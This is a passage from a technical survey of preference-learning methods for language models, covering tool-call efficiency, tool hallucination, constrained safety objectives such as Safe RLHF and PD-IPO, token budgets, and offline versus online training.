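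*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) derives the masked loss for DPO. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens it writes and the tool's probabilities for the outputs it returns. The tool's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference model, so they cancel in each log-ratio, leaving only the terms for the model's own tokens.

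The full derivation also contains a term for luck, which measures how much better or worse each tool result was than the average result of that call. A Countdown expression always has the same value in Python, so the term is zero and the masked loss is exact. But web search results can vary. Suppose two trajectories make the same search, which returns a useful page half the time, and only the first trajectory gets one. If the expected reward is 0.9 with a useful page and 0.3 without one, luck adds 0.3 to the first trajectory and subtracts 0.3 from the second. If the first then ends in a correct answer and the second in a wrong one, their rewards differ by 1. Luck accounts for 0.6 of this difference, so only 0.4 should count towards the model's choices, but the masked loss attributes all of it to them.

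Xiong, Shi and their co-authors worked with a code interpreter, where this problem hardly arises, and ranked trajectories only by their final answers. Their training raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B by 2.2 points on GSM8K, to 86.3%, and by 3.5 points on MATH, to 54.5%. The loss printed in the paper swaps the chosen and rejected trajectories, which would train the model towards wrong answers, so the code presumably uses the correct order.

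### Trajectories with the same beginning

Two trajectories may start with the same calls before they diverge. With summed log-probabilities, the shared part cancels out of the margin, but everything after the split still contributes to it, including text that has little to do with the decision the trainer cares about.

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) deals with this by including only the diverging turns in the DPO loss. The team follows both trajectories to the end and labels each pair by which one succeeds. The 1,150 pairs thus train the model on single decisions, although luck later in a trajectory can still produce a misleading label.

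*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) narrows the loss even further, to the words that express the model's verdicts. The model checks the claims in a long text by searching the web. Each pair starts from a trajectory in which the model found enough evidence but still reached a wrong verdict, and the chosen response corrects that verdict. Of the 794 pairs, 405 correct a false "supported" and 389 a false "unsupported", so the model can't lower the loss by always giving the same verdict.

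After DPO on these pairs, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B accepted 34.2% of unsupported claims, down from 38.5%, and its overall score rose slightly. The two sides of each pair are nearly identical, as in the Countdown pairs that failed, but these pairs contain the model's own mistakes. They teach it to read search results better, not to search less. SFT had already taught it to need only three or four searches per text, compared with almost 16 for the rival that searched least.

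### Fewer calls for the same answer

Models often call tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) classed a GSM8K word problem as simple if a model solved it without tools in at least half of eight tries, and as complex otherwise. For six models used through an API, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, access to tools lowered average accuracy on simple problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on complex ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. Both changes may be partly regression to the mean, if the same tries were used to class the problems and to measure accuracy without tools. But regression to the mean doesn't explain why the models used tools almost as often on simple problems (0.53 calls on average) as on complex ones (0.58).

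To correct this, the team sampled 1,024 answers to each GSM8K training problem and built DPO pairs that favour correct answers with minimal tool use over answers with excessive use. After training on these pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model used tools 82.8% less, and its accuracy rose by about 3%. This is the largest reduction in calls in these DPO experiments, but grade-school word problems make it easier to achieve because current models can solve most of them without tools. A harder test would require the model to drop wasteful calls while keeping the necessary ones.

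### Tool-Light's rules for choosing pairs

Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, tried to do both. Their method, Tool-Light, trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search engine and a code interpreter. After SFT, it keeps only prompts that the original model answered wrongly without tools, so a tool is likely to help.

The trainer samples trajectories in two ways. Some are ordinary independent samples. Others branch off from a first trajectory at the steps where the model's entropy is highest, meaning that many continuations are plausible. Branching saves computation because the samples share their beginnings. The pairs then follow these rules:

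| Stage | Prompts | Chosen trajectory | Rejected trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DPO round, branched samples | All | Correct, with the fewest calls and lowest entropy | Wrong, with more calls than the chosen one |
| First DPO round, ordinary samples | All | Shortest correct | Wrong and longer than the chosen one |
| Later loops | Easy | Correct, with fewer calls and lowest entropy | Wrong, with the most calls |
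| Later loops | Hard | Correct, with the longest reasoning | Wrong, with the shortest reasoning |

Every pair prefers a correct trajectory over a wrong one, and the number of calls and the amount of text affect only which pairs are selected. In the first round, the rejected trajectory always has more calls or more text, so a policy could rank every pair correctly just by favouring less effort. The rule for hard prompts counteracts this by using short wrong attempts as the rejected trajectories. In the later loops, a prompt counts as hard if it has fewer than half as many correct trajectories as wrong ones.

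The team tested the model on six mathematics datasets and four sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The document questions, in the last four rows before the average, are scored by word overlap with the reference answer.

| Dataset | After SFT | After all DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| MATH | 85.6 | 87.4 |
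| MATH-500 | 77.2 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| HotpotQA | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| MuSiQue | 22.8 | 25.0 |
| Bamboogle | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| Average | 56.6 | 58.0 |

DPO added 1.4 points on average, most of it in the first round, which raised the average to 57.4. The change on each of the two AIME sets was one problem. SFT raised the average far more, since the original model averaged only 35.3 when prompted to use the tools. The paper also compares Tool-Light with a Tool-Star model, but that model's ten scores are identical to the SFT checkpoint's, so the comparison adds no new evidence.

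The paper measures tool-use efficiency by dividing the score on each question by the number of tool calls. Tool-Light reached 0.44, higher than the other methods. This measure can rise because answers improve or because the model makes fewer calls. It is undefined for responses that make no calls, even though those would use the fewest.

The gain from DPO depended on how the pairs were chosen. The average score fell to 53.6 with randomly picked chosen trajectories and to 53.9 with randomly picked rejected ones, both worse than the 56.6 the SFT model scored without DPO. The score also peaked after two of the later loops and fell to 54.1 after five, perhaps because few useful pairs were left.

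### Editing out the wasted calls

A trainer can cut waste from an existing trajectory instead of sampling a less wasteful one. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 6,196 trajectories that answer questions about images by searching the web. GPT-5.4 marked which rounds supplied facts that later rounds used, producing a dependency graph.

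In one example, the user asks who founded SAGE Publishing and who set up its first office abroad. One search finds the founder, another finds nothing new, and a visit to the company's history page gives the rest of the answer. No later round uses the fruitless search, so "leaf pruning" removes it. "Strict merging" also combines rounds that depend on the same earlier rounds and are used by the same later ones. "Relaxed merging" requires only that the rounds depend on the same earlier ones. In some versions, a language model rewrites the combined reasoning as one passage. For comparison, the team had a language model delete rounds it considered redundant, without using the graph.

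Each edit yields a cost pair, with the edited trajectory chosen and the raw one rejected, and both have the same final answer. The team used DPO with a likelihood term on the chosen trajectory and tried two starting points, a model fine-tuned on the raw trajectories and one fine-tuned on the edited ones. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four benchmarks. All the DPO rows are for runs that started from the model fine-tuned on raw trajectories.

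| Training | Accuracy | Messages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on raw trajectories | 48.4% | 23.9 | 20,900 |
| SFT on pruned trajectories | 50.0% | 15.9 | 14,700 |
| SFT on strictly merged, rewritten trajectories | 48.1% | 14.3 | 11,000 |
| DPO, pruning pairs | 47.2% | 11.6 | 4,800 |
| DPO, strict-merging pairs | 48.9% | 11.4 | 4,500 |
| DPO, relaxed-merging pairs with rewriting | 47.0% | 10.2 | 4,000 |
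| DPO, pairs from deletion without the graph | Diverged | – | – |

DPO cut token use by about 80%, far more than the difference within the pairs, where pruning removed only 16% of the tokens from edited trajectories. Those trajectories averaged 3,700 tokens before editing, while the model trained on raw data used 20,900 tokens per question in testing. Most of the savings probably came from stopping long, unproductive runs, which could last up to 128 rounds in the test.

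The average accuracy hides a loss on MMSearch, a benchmark of 171 questions that tests search with images and text. Accuracy there fell by 4 to 11 points in all five DPO runs that worked, which is unlikely to be chance even with so few questions. Starting from the model fine-tuned on edited trajectories preserved more accuracy, with changes on MMSearch between −3.5 and +2.3 points for the same five kinds of pair. Token use still fell, but by less.

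The run that diverged used pairs made by deletion without the graph, which can remove a fact that later text relies on. It also started from a model fine-tuned on the raw trajectories, so the chosen responses were unlike the model's own output. The likelihood term was evidently not enough to prevent the divergence. The same pairs worked when training started from a model fine-tuned on the edited trajectories, raising accuracy from 44.3% to 45.9% and reducing token use from 19,500 to about 5,100.

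The advantage of SFT on pruned data is less certain than it looks, because the team tested four checkpoints of the pruned-data model on the benchmarks and reported the best, but tested only one checkpoint of the raw-data model. The other three pruned-data checkpoints scored between 45.1% and 47.9%, below the raw-data model's 48.4%.

### Declining when the tool is missing

A model may also call a tool that doesn't exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with requests that require one of 296 specific tools. In one condition the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should say that the tool is missing. Inventing a tool or its output counts as a hallucination.

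The team applied DPO to ReCall-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. In pairs where the needed tool was missing, the chosen response declined and the rejected one made up a call and its result. To keep the model from declining everything, the team also included pairs where the tool was available. In these, the chosen response called the tool and the rejected one refused. The reward in the last column measures success on tasks that need tools.

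| Model | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO undid over 60% of the increase in hallucinations, but also about half of the gain in usefulness. One DPO run can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that fewer hallucinations inevitably mean a less useful model. Their pairs for available tools contrast a correct call with a refusal, so those pairs contain no examples of tools used badly. A different mix of pairs might have preserved more of the model's usefulness.

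*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), by contrast, reports that a small amount of DPO reduced hallucinated tool calls and made reasoning more stable. In some of the preference pairs, any response that called an undeclared tool was rejected. Other pairs ranked responses by correctness alone, with and without tools. About 10,000 pairs worked as well as 50,000. The starting models differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the correctness pairs caused the different result, but it is some evidence that the trade-off can be avoided.

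### Charging for calls in the reward

Online reinforcement learning can include a penalty for each tool call in the reward, so the trainer can set how much a call must improve accuracy to be worth making. A Stanford student project tried this on Countdown, using Qwen2.5-0.5B with Python as the tool. SFT first taught the model to test an expression, compare its value with the target and try again. RLOO then trained it on a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.02 per call, with larger penalties for failed calls and for answering when the last result didn't match the target.

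| Measure | After tool SFT | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.469 | 0.535 |
| Pass@16 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Python calls per response | 3.26 | 4.63 |
| Average reward | 0.394 | 0.431 |

The model made 1.37 more calls despite the penalty on each one. These calls reduced the reward by about 0.027, but single-try accuracy rose by 0.066, so the net reward was higher. The penalty would have had to be almost 0.05 per call to cancel the gain. A preference for fewer calls among correct answers doesn't weigh calls against accuracy in this way, so it favours the trajectory with fewer calls even if a habit of checking once more would solve more problems overall.

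The test had only 50 prompts, so the rise in pass@16 amounts to six more problems solved. The RLOO model reached 0.86 when the test allowed eight rounds of calls, but with five rounds it reached only 0.74, the same as the SFT model. The project report gives the eight-round limit only for the RLOO model, so a higher limit may also explain part of the increase in calls.

Larger experiments show that reinforcement learning can also reduce calls. Zeng and colleagues found that models rewarded only for correct answers made more calls as training went on. A reward that balanced correctness with efficiency cut calls by 66.7% for a 7B model and 60.7% for a 32B one, without losing accuracy. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the question. On all three models tested, this led to 18 to 25% fewer calls and better average performance than GRPO, which, like RLOO,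 scores each response against others for the same prompt.

*CARE-PO* (2026) warns that efficiency rewards can make a model almost stop calling tools, so it gives each task its own reference number of calls, estimated before training. The team tested three model sizes at two settings each on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. In five of the six cases, the model succeeded more often and made fewer calls than before training. In the sixth, its success rate stayed the same and it made 58.6% fewer calls.

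## Can a cost limit be built into the objective itself?

Ranking responses by correctness minus λ times their token count requires the trainer to choose λ, the penalty per token, before training. The trainer finds out how long the responses have become only after training, and has to choose another λ and train again if they are still too long. With a constrained objective, the trainer instead sets the highest acceptable average token count, and the training procedure searches for the λ that meets it.

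### From a price to a limit

With a limit d on the average cost, the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average cost ≤ d

A Lagrange multiplier, λ ≥ 0, turns the limit into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = average of [r(x, y) − λ × (c(x, y) − d)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training maximises L over policies and minimises it over λ. If the average cost is above d, raising λ lowers L without end, so a policy that breaks the limit can't be the solution. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, and the rest is the RLHF objective with r − λc in place of r. The formula for the best policy therefore carries over from the derivation of DPO:

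π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has a detailed response with reward 0.7 and cost 0.75, and a cautious one with reward 0.3 and cost 0.25. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the best margin of the detailed response over the cautious one is 4 − 5λ, so the preference reverses at λ = 0.8.

| λ | r − λc, detailed | r − λc, cautious | Probability of the detailed response | Average cost |
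|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

The search for λ alternates between improving the policy and correcting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η is a step size. With a limit of 0.4, η = 1 and a start at 0, λ takes the values 0.34, 0.65, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.94, and settles at 0.97. The policy then gives the detailed response 30% of the time. With a limit of 0.8, λ would stay at 0, because the policy meets that limit without any penalty.

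A trainer who had guessed λ = 0.97 at the start would have ended with the same policy. So in theory, a limit saves the trainer from searching for λ but doesn't make better trade-offs possible.

### Harm as cost

In this literature, cost usually means harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to language models. Labellers ranked responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings determine only differences in cost, but a limit needs a zero point, so the team used the safety marks to set zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe.

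Asking two separate questions also made the labels more consistent. Labellers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning on Alpaca-7B, with λ adjusted during training. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the responses more helpful. In a separate comparison, the adjusted λ did better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. In theory, the right fixed weight should do equally well, so the advantage must come from how training proceeded or from gaps between the fixed weights tested, which included none between 2 and 5.

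### A DPO loss for the trade-off

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes two direct methods, PD-DPO and PD-IPO. "PD" stands for primal-dual; primal-dual algorithms alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. Each method trains one policy for reward alone and another that trades reward against cost.

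Ordinary DPO doesn't fit this problem, because nobody has ranked the pairs by r − λc. One dataset ranks them by reward and another by cost. PD-DPO solves the formula for the best policy for c instead of r. For a pair ranked by cost, let h be the trade-off policy's margin of the costlier response over the cheaper one, and h_r the same margin under the reward-only policy. The gap in cost is then (β/λ)(h_r − h), and the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

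L = −log σ((β/λ) × (h_r − h))

Compared with the reward-only policy, training therefore lowers the probability of the higher-cost response relative to the lower-cost one. Wei and colleagues prove that this loss has the same best policies as the Safe RLHF procedure at the same λ.

But the loss has the same problem as DPO when judges all agree. If every judge finds the detailed response more harmful, the best policy never gives it, whatever the value of λ, so adjusting λ can't bring the policy to a chosen cost limit. The proofs avoid this by bounding the costs that the policy can imply, but the experiments don't enforce the bound.

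### PD-IPO step by step

PD-IPO replaces the reward with IPO's win rate, a_r(y), measured against responses from the reference model. It replaces the cost with a second win rate, a_c(y), which is the probability that a judge finds y costlier than a reference response. The limit, κ, applies to the policy's average a_c. The experiments use κ = 0.4, so the policy's responses may be judged costlier than the reference model's in at most 40% of comparisons. The reference model itself averages 0.5. Because the limit is relative, a policy could meet it and still be harmful if the reference model is very harmful.

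The numbers in the example above are such win rates if judges find the detailed response more helpful 90% of the time and more harmful every time, and if a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win.

1. Estimate a_r for each response by comparing it with many samples from the reference model.
2. Train the reward-only policy with an IPO loss whose target margin is (a_r(y) − a_r(y′))/β. In the example, this is 4.
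3. Estimate a_c in the same way, from judgements of cost.
4. Train the trade-off policy with the rearranged loss, (h_r − h − (λ/β) × (a_c(y) − a_c(y′)))². In the example, this is (4 − h − 5λ)², which is lowest at h = 4 − 5λ.
5. Estimate the new policy's average a_c from samples of the reference model, weighting each by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models.
6. Add η × (estimate − κ) to λ, keep λ between a small positive minimum and a fixed maximum, and return to step 4.

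The final output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Because PD-IPO uses a squared loss, λ has a finite effect even when the judges are unanimous.

Standard IPO needs only one label per pair, whereas PD-IPO estimates the win rates. The experiments use 1,000 comparisons for each estimate, which is practical only with an automatic judge. Even with that many, an estimate can have a standard error of 0.016, which becomes 0.16 in the target margin at β = 0.1.

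Wei and colleagues prove that the loss in step 4 has the same best policy as the Lagrangian for any positive λ. They also bound how much reward the final mixture loses and how far it can exceed the limit. Both bounds shrink with more rounds, comparisons and samples. The proof doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, but it assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit and that the trainer knows a large enough maximum for λ. It also treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response, and assumes that each training step finds the exact minimum, neither of which is true of a language model.

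The bounds also depend on the largest factor by which the policy raises any response's probability above the reference model's. The paper caps this factor at exp((1 + λ_max)/β), where λ_max is the maximum value of λ. With the experimental settings of β = 0.1 and λ_max = 4, the cap is about 5 × 10²¹. The real factor may be far smaller, but the theorem alone gives no useful guarantee for a run of ordinary size.

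The code also departs from the theory by averaging log-probabilities over tokens when it computes the margins. The proof and the original derivation of IPO both use the probability of the whole response.

### The measured trade-off

The table shows average scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models on that project's test prompts. Safety is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better in every column. SafeDPO is an earlier direct method that trains a single policy.

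| Method | Llama-3-8B, safety | Llama-3-8B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 2 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

Raising λ in PD-DPO makes the model safer but less helpful, as intended. PD-IPO scores better than every other row except on Qwen's helpfulness, where PD-DPO at λ = 1 scores higher. However, each result comes from one training run, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss because the training data also differed. PD-IPO was trained on responses sampled from the reference model, with estimated win rates, while PD-DPO was trained on ready-made pairs with one label each.

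Every λ in this table is fixed, so these runs don't test whether the method can meet a limit. The best evidence on that comes from PD-DPO on Alpaca-7B. The experiment started from the model trained at λ = 2 and updated λ for 20 steps, estimating the cost from the safety labels of 1,024 stored examples.

| Limit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 12.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.20 | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| 1.24 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
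| 1.28 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 1.40 | 0.8 | 8.1 |

A looser limit gave a more helpful and less safe model, so the limit does affect training. But its value is a poor guide to the resulting level of harm. At a limit of 1.20 the measured average cost was −10.1, and loosening the limit by only 0.08 raised the average cost by 7. The estimates from reweighted safety labels are evidently on a different scale from the cost model's scores. A trainer would have to find the right limit by trial and error, which the multiplier was meant to make unnecessary.

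Errors in the reward-only policy also carry over to the final policy. When Wei and colleagues trained the reward-only policy on 1% of its data, PD-DPO's helpfulness at λ = 3 fell from 0.14 to −0.69 on Alpaca-7B, while its safety rose from 10.6 to 12.1.

### Both objectives in one loss

Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO) needs neither a second policy nor a multiplier. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, start from pairs ranked by helpfulness and add a safety label s to each response, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The loss is

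L = (h − (1.5 × s_more − 0.5 × s_less − α)/τ)²

where h is the margin of the more helpful response over the less helpful one, s_more and s_less are their safety labels, and α is a constant. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, the target margins are:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1/τ |
| Safe | Safe | 1/(2τ) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −1/(2τ) |
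| Unsafe | Safe | −1/τ |

For two safe responses, BFPO is ordinary IPO, so *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) restates it as IPO with a τ that varies from pair to pair. A negative target reverses the ranking, so if both responses are unsafe, the less helpful one is preferred, on the grounds that thorough harmful instructions are worse than poor ones.

Zhang, Torr and their co-authors prove that, when α = 0, the loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the product of safety and helpfulness, with a constant added to each before multiplying. The formula determines how safety trades off against helpfulness, so a trainer can't specify a particular level of safety.

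They trained Mistral-7B on equal amounts of helpfulness and safety data. The model gave harmless responses to 95.2% of harmful prompts after BFPO, 89.8% after IPO and 39.7% after DPO, with AlpacaEval scores of 13.3, 13.2 and 14.7. Plain IPO on the same data therefore achieved most of the improvement in harmlessness over DPO. The safety labels made more difference when the team further trained Zephyr-7B, a model already trained with DPO, on 1,500 harmful prompts. BFPO raised its share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO raised it to 74.4% and IPO to 72.8%. Wei and colleagues didn't include BFPO in their comparison, so they haven't shown that the more complex PD-IPO works better than this simpler loss.

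BFPO could also rank responses by correctness and token count, but correctness has to take the place of safety, and brevity the place of helpfulness. If "safe" instead meant "within the token limit", a short wrong answer would rank above a long correct one. For the earlier example of two correct responses, A (120 tokens) and B (600), and two wrong ones, C (40) and D (900), this mapping gives the order A, B, D, C. DAST's scores produce the same order.

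### Does the method carry over to tokens?

The problem is easier when the cost is a token count, because nobody has to judge which response has the higher cost. Steps 1 and 3 of PD-IPO reduce to running a verifier and counting tokens. The reward-only policy is also unnecessary, because its margin only estimates a difference in reward that the verifier now provides. This leaves the squared loss for a known score from the discussion of token costs, with r − λc as the score. PD-IPO adds only the update of λ, which needs the current policy's average length. A trainer can measure that length by sampling some responses in each round.

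The direct evidence for such an update comes from online reinforcement learning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget of B tokens on the average response and give each response the reward

r − λ × max((length − B)/B, 0)

After each batch, λ rises if the average length exceeds B and falls otherwise. When length was penalised without the cut-off at zero, responses became extremely short early in training. λ is also capped at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response allowed, so that a correct response never scores below a wrong one. With B = 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the cap is 1.

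With that budget, DeepScaleR-1.5B used 52% fewer tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, and its average pass@1 fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Reinforcement learning without a budget used 33% fewer tokens and scored 48.4%. The model trained with the budget still averaged 2,462 tokens across the benchmarks, and 3,976 on AIME 2024, because the budget applied only to the training prompts, which were easier than the benchmark problems.

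*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem by minimising length subject to a floor on performance, with the multiplier penalising any fall below the floor. This seems better suited to a trainer who knows what accuracy a task requires but has no token budget in mind.

### When an average is not enough

An average limit allows individual responses to exceed it. For example, nine responses of 100 tokens and one of 2,100 meet an average limit of 300. This flexibility is useful for limiting tokens, since hard prompts need longer responses, but it is a serious weakness for limiting harm, because nine very safe responses don't make up for a dangerous one. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to stay below the limit, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter condition.

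*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, even on average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes stricter alternatives, such as a limit that must hold with high confidence or a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

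For agents with a spending budget, it is natural to limit how often they exceed it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) keeps a separate multiplier for each budget and raises it when the share of runs over that budget exceeds a tolerance. A run far over budget therefore counts no more than one slightly over.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, put the limit back in the data. They train networks to plan delivery routes under hard constraints such as time windows, and say that multiplier-based methods need careful tuning for each problem. Their rule ranks every route that meets the constraints above every route that breaks one, and ranks the valid routes by cost. If correctness is the constraint and tokens are the cost, it ranks correct responses the same way as the correctness-first rule for token costs. That rule needs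 no λ, but it can't hold the average length to a chosen number.

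## What kind of model comes out, compared with online reinforcement learning?

Preference training on fixed pairs and online reinforcement learning can start from the same model and use the same verifier. The main difference is that online reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses from the policy as the policy changes.

### Four comparisons on Countdown

Four student projects at Stanford trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown with SFT, IPO and RLOO. Sierra and Xie ran one, and Li ran another. The other two went on to study sampling temperature and Python tools. The table gives the results without tools.

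| Project | Measure | SFT | IPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra and Xie | Pass@1 | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.580 |
| | Pass@16 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Li | Pass@1 | 0.338 | 0.353 | 0.478 |
| | Pass@8 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Temperature project | Pass@1 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| | Pass@32 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Python project | Pass@1 | 0.335 | 0.358 | 0.601 |
| | Pass@16 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

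In every project, the RLOO model's single-try accuracy was 12 to 24 points higher than the IPO model's. With many samples the advantage disappeared, and in the temperature project the RLOO model solved six fewer prompts than the IPO model.

These are course projects with 50 test prompts each, so they illustrate the effect but don't establish it. The standard error is about 0.06, or three prompts, for a pass@k near 0.75, and at most 0.07 for pass@1. Training adds more variation, since Sierra and Xie gained 7.6 points from IPO with the same β, learning rate and number of epochs that lowered accuracy in Li's scan of IPO settings. Li also started RLOO from the IPO model, while Sierra and Xie started it from the SFT model.

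Dividing pass@1 by pass@16 gives the average solve rate on the prompts a model solved at least once in 16 tries. In the Python project, this rate was 0.47 after SFT, 0.48 after IPO and 0.81 after RLOO. RLOO mainly made the model reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes.

### What each method can learn from

RLOO samples a group of responses to a prompt and scores each one by its own reward minus the average reward of the others. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one scores 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and each wrong one scores 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This explains why RLOO can raise pass@1 a lot without the model solving many new prompts.

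IPO learns from the two finished responses in each pair, and the training also affects similar text. But if the model takes a step that appears in neither response, it has no example of how to continue. The Countdown pairs came ready-made, so they may not contain the mistakes this model makes.

The difference should matter most at a high sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose a response is correct only if the model picks the right one of two tokens at each of 20 points. The table shows how often the response is correct.

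| Probability of the right token at T = 1 | Correct at T = 0.6 | Correct at T = 1 | Correct at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 82% | 40% |

In the temperature project, pass@32 fell from 0.84 at T = 1 to 0.68 at T = 1.5 for both the SFT model and the IPO model. The RLOO model's pass@1 fell from 0.50 at T = 0.6 to 0.36 at T = 1.5, but its pass@32 rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The students attribute the difference to RLOO training on the model's own samples, including unusual ones, whereas IPO gives little feedback on responses unlike those in its preference pairs. The SFT model did just as badly as the IPO model, so IPO seems to have left an existing weakness in place rather than created a new one.

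A simpler explanation for the RLOO result is that RLOO may make the model more certain of each token, as in the second row of the table. Its answers would then degrade less at a high temperature and vary less at a low one, so extra samples at T = 0.6 would add little. Comparing the models at temperatures that give them equal entropy would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Fresh responses matter more than the loss

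The Countdown projects change the loss and the source of the responses at the same time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied them separately in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a verifier, pairing a random correct response with a random wrong one. For offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses before training. For online DPO, the current model generated new ones at every step. "Semi-online" DPO updated the generating model every 10 or 100 steps. They also trained a model with GRPO, an online method.

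| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on MATH-500, and the methods with fresher responses gained 9.8 to 11.5. DPO and GRPO did about equally well once the responses were fresh, so the choice of loss explains little of the gap. Generating new responses at every step was also unnecessary. The reported standard errors, 1.1 to 1.6 points on MATH-500, cover variation between sampled answers but not between training runs, so the order of the last four rows is weak evidence of which method is better.

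On chat prompts, where a reward model ranked the responses, the gap was much wider. With GPT-4o as judge, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.4% with offline DPO, to 59.1% with GRPO and to 62.8% with online DPO.

How stale the responses can be seems to depend on the loss. In *Humanline* (2025), GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did significantly worse when the trainer sampled a large batch every 64 steps than when it sampled a small batch every step. Changing how GRPO clips its updates removed the difference, and both sampling schedules then reached 59.3% on MATH-500. Lanchantin and colleagues needed no such correction for DPO at an interval of 100 steps, though they used a different model and data.

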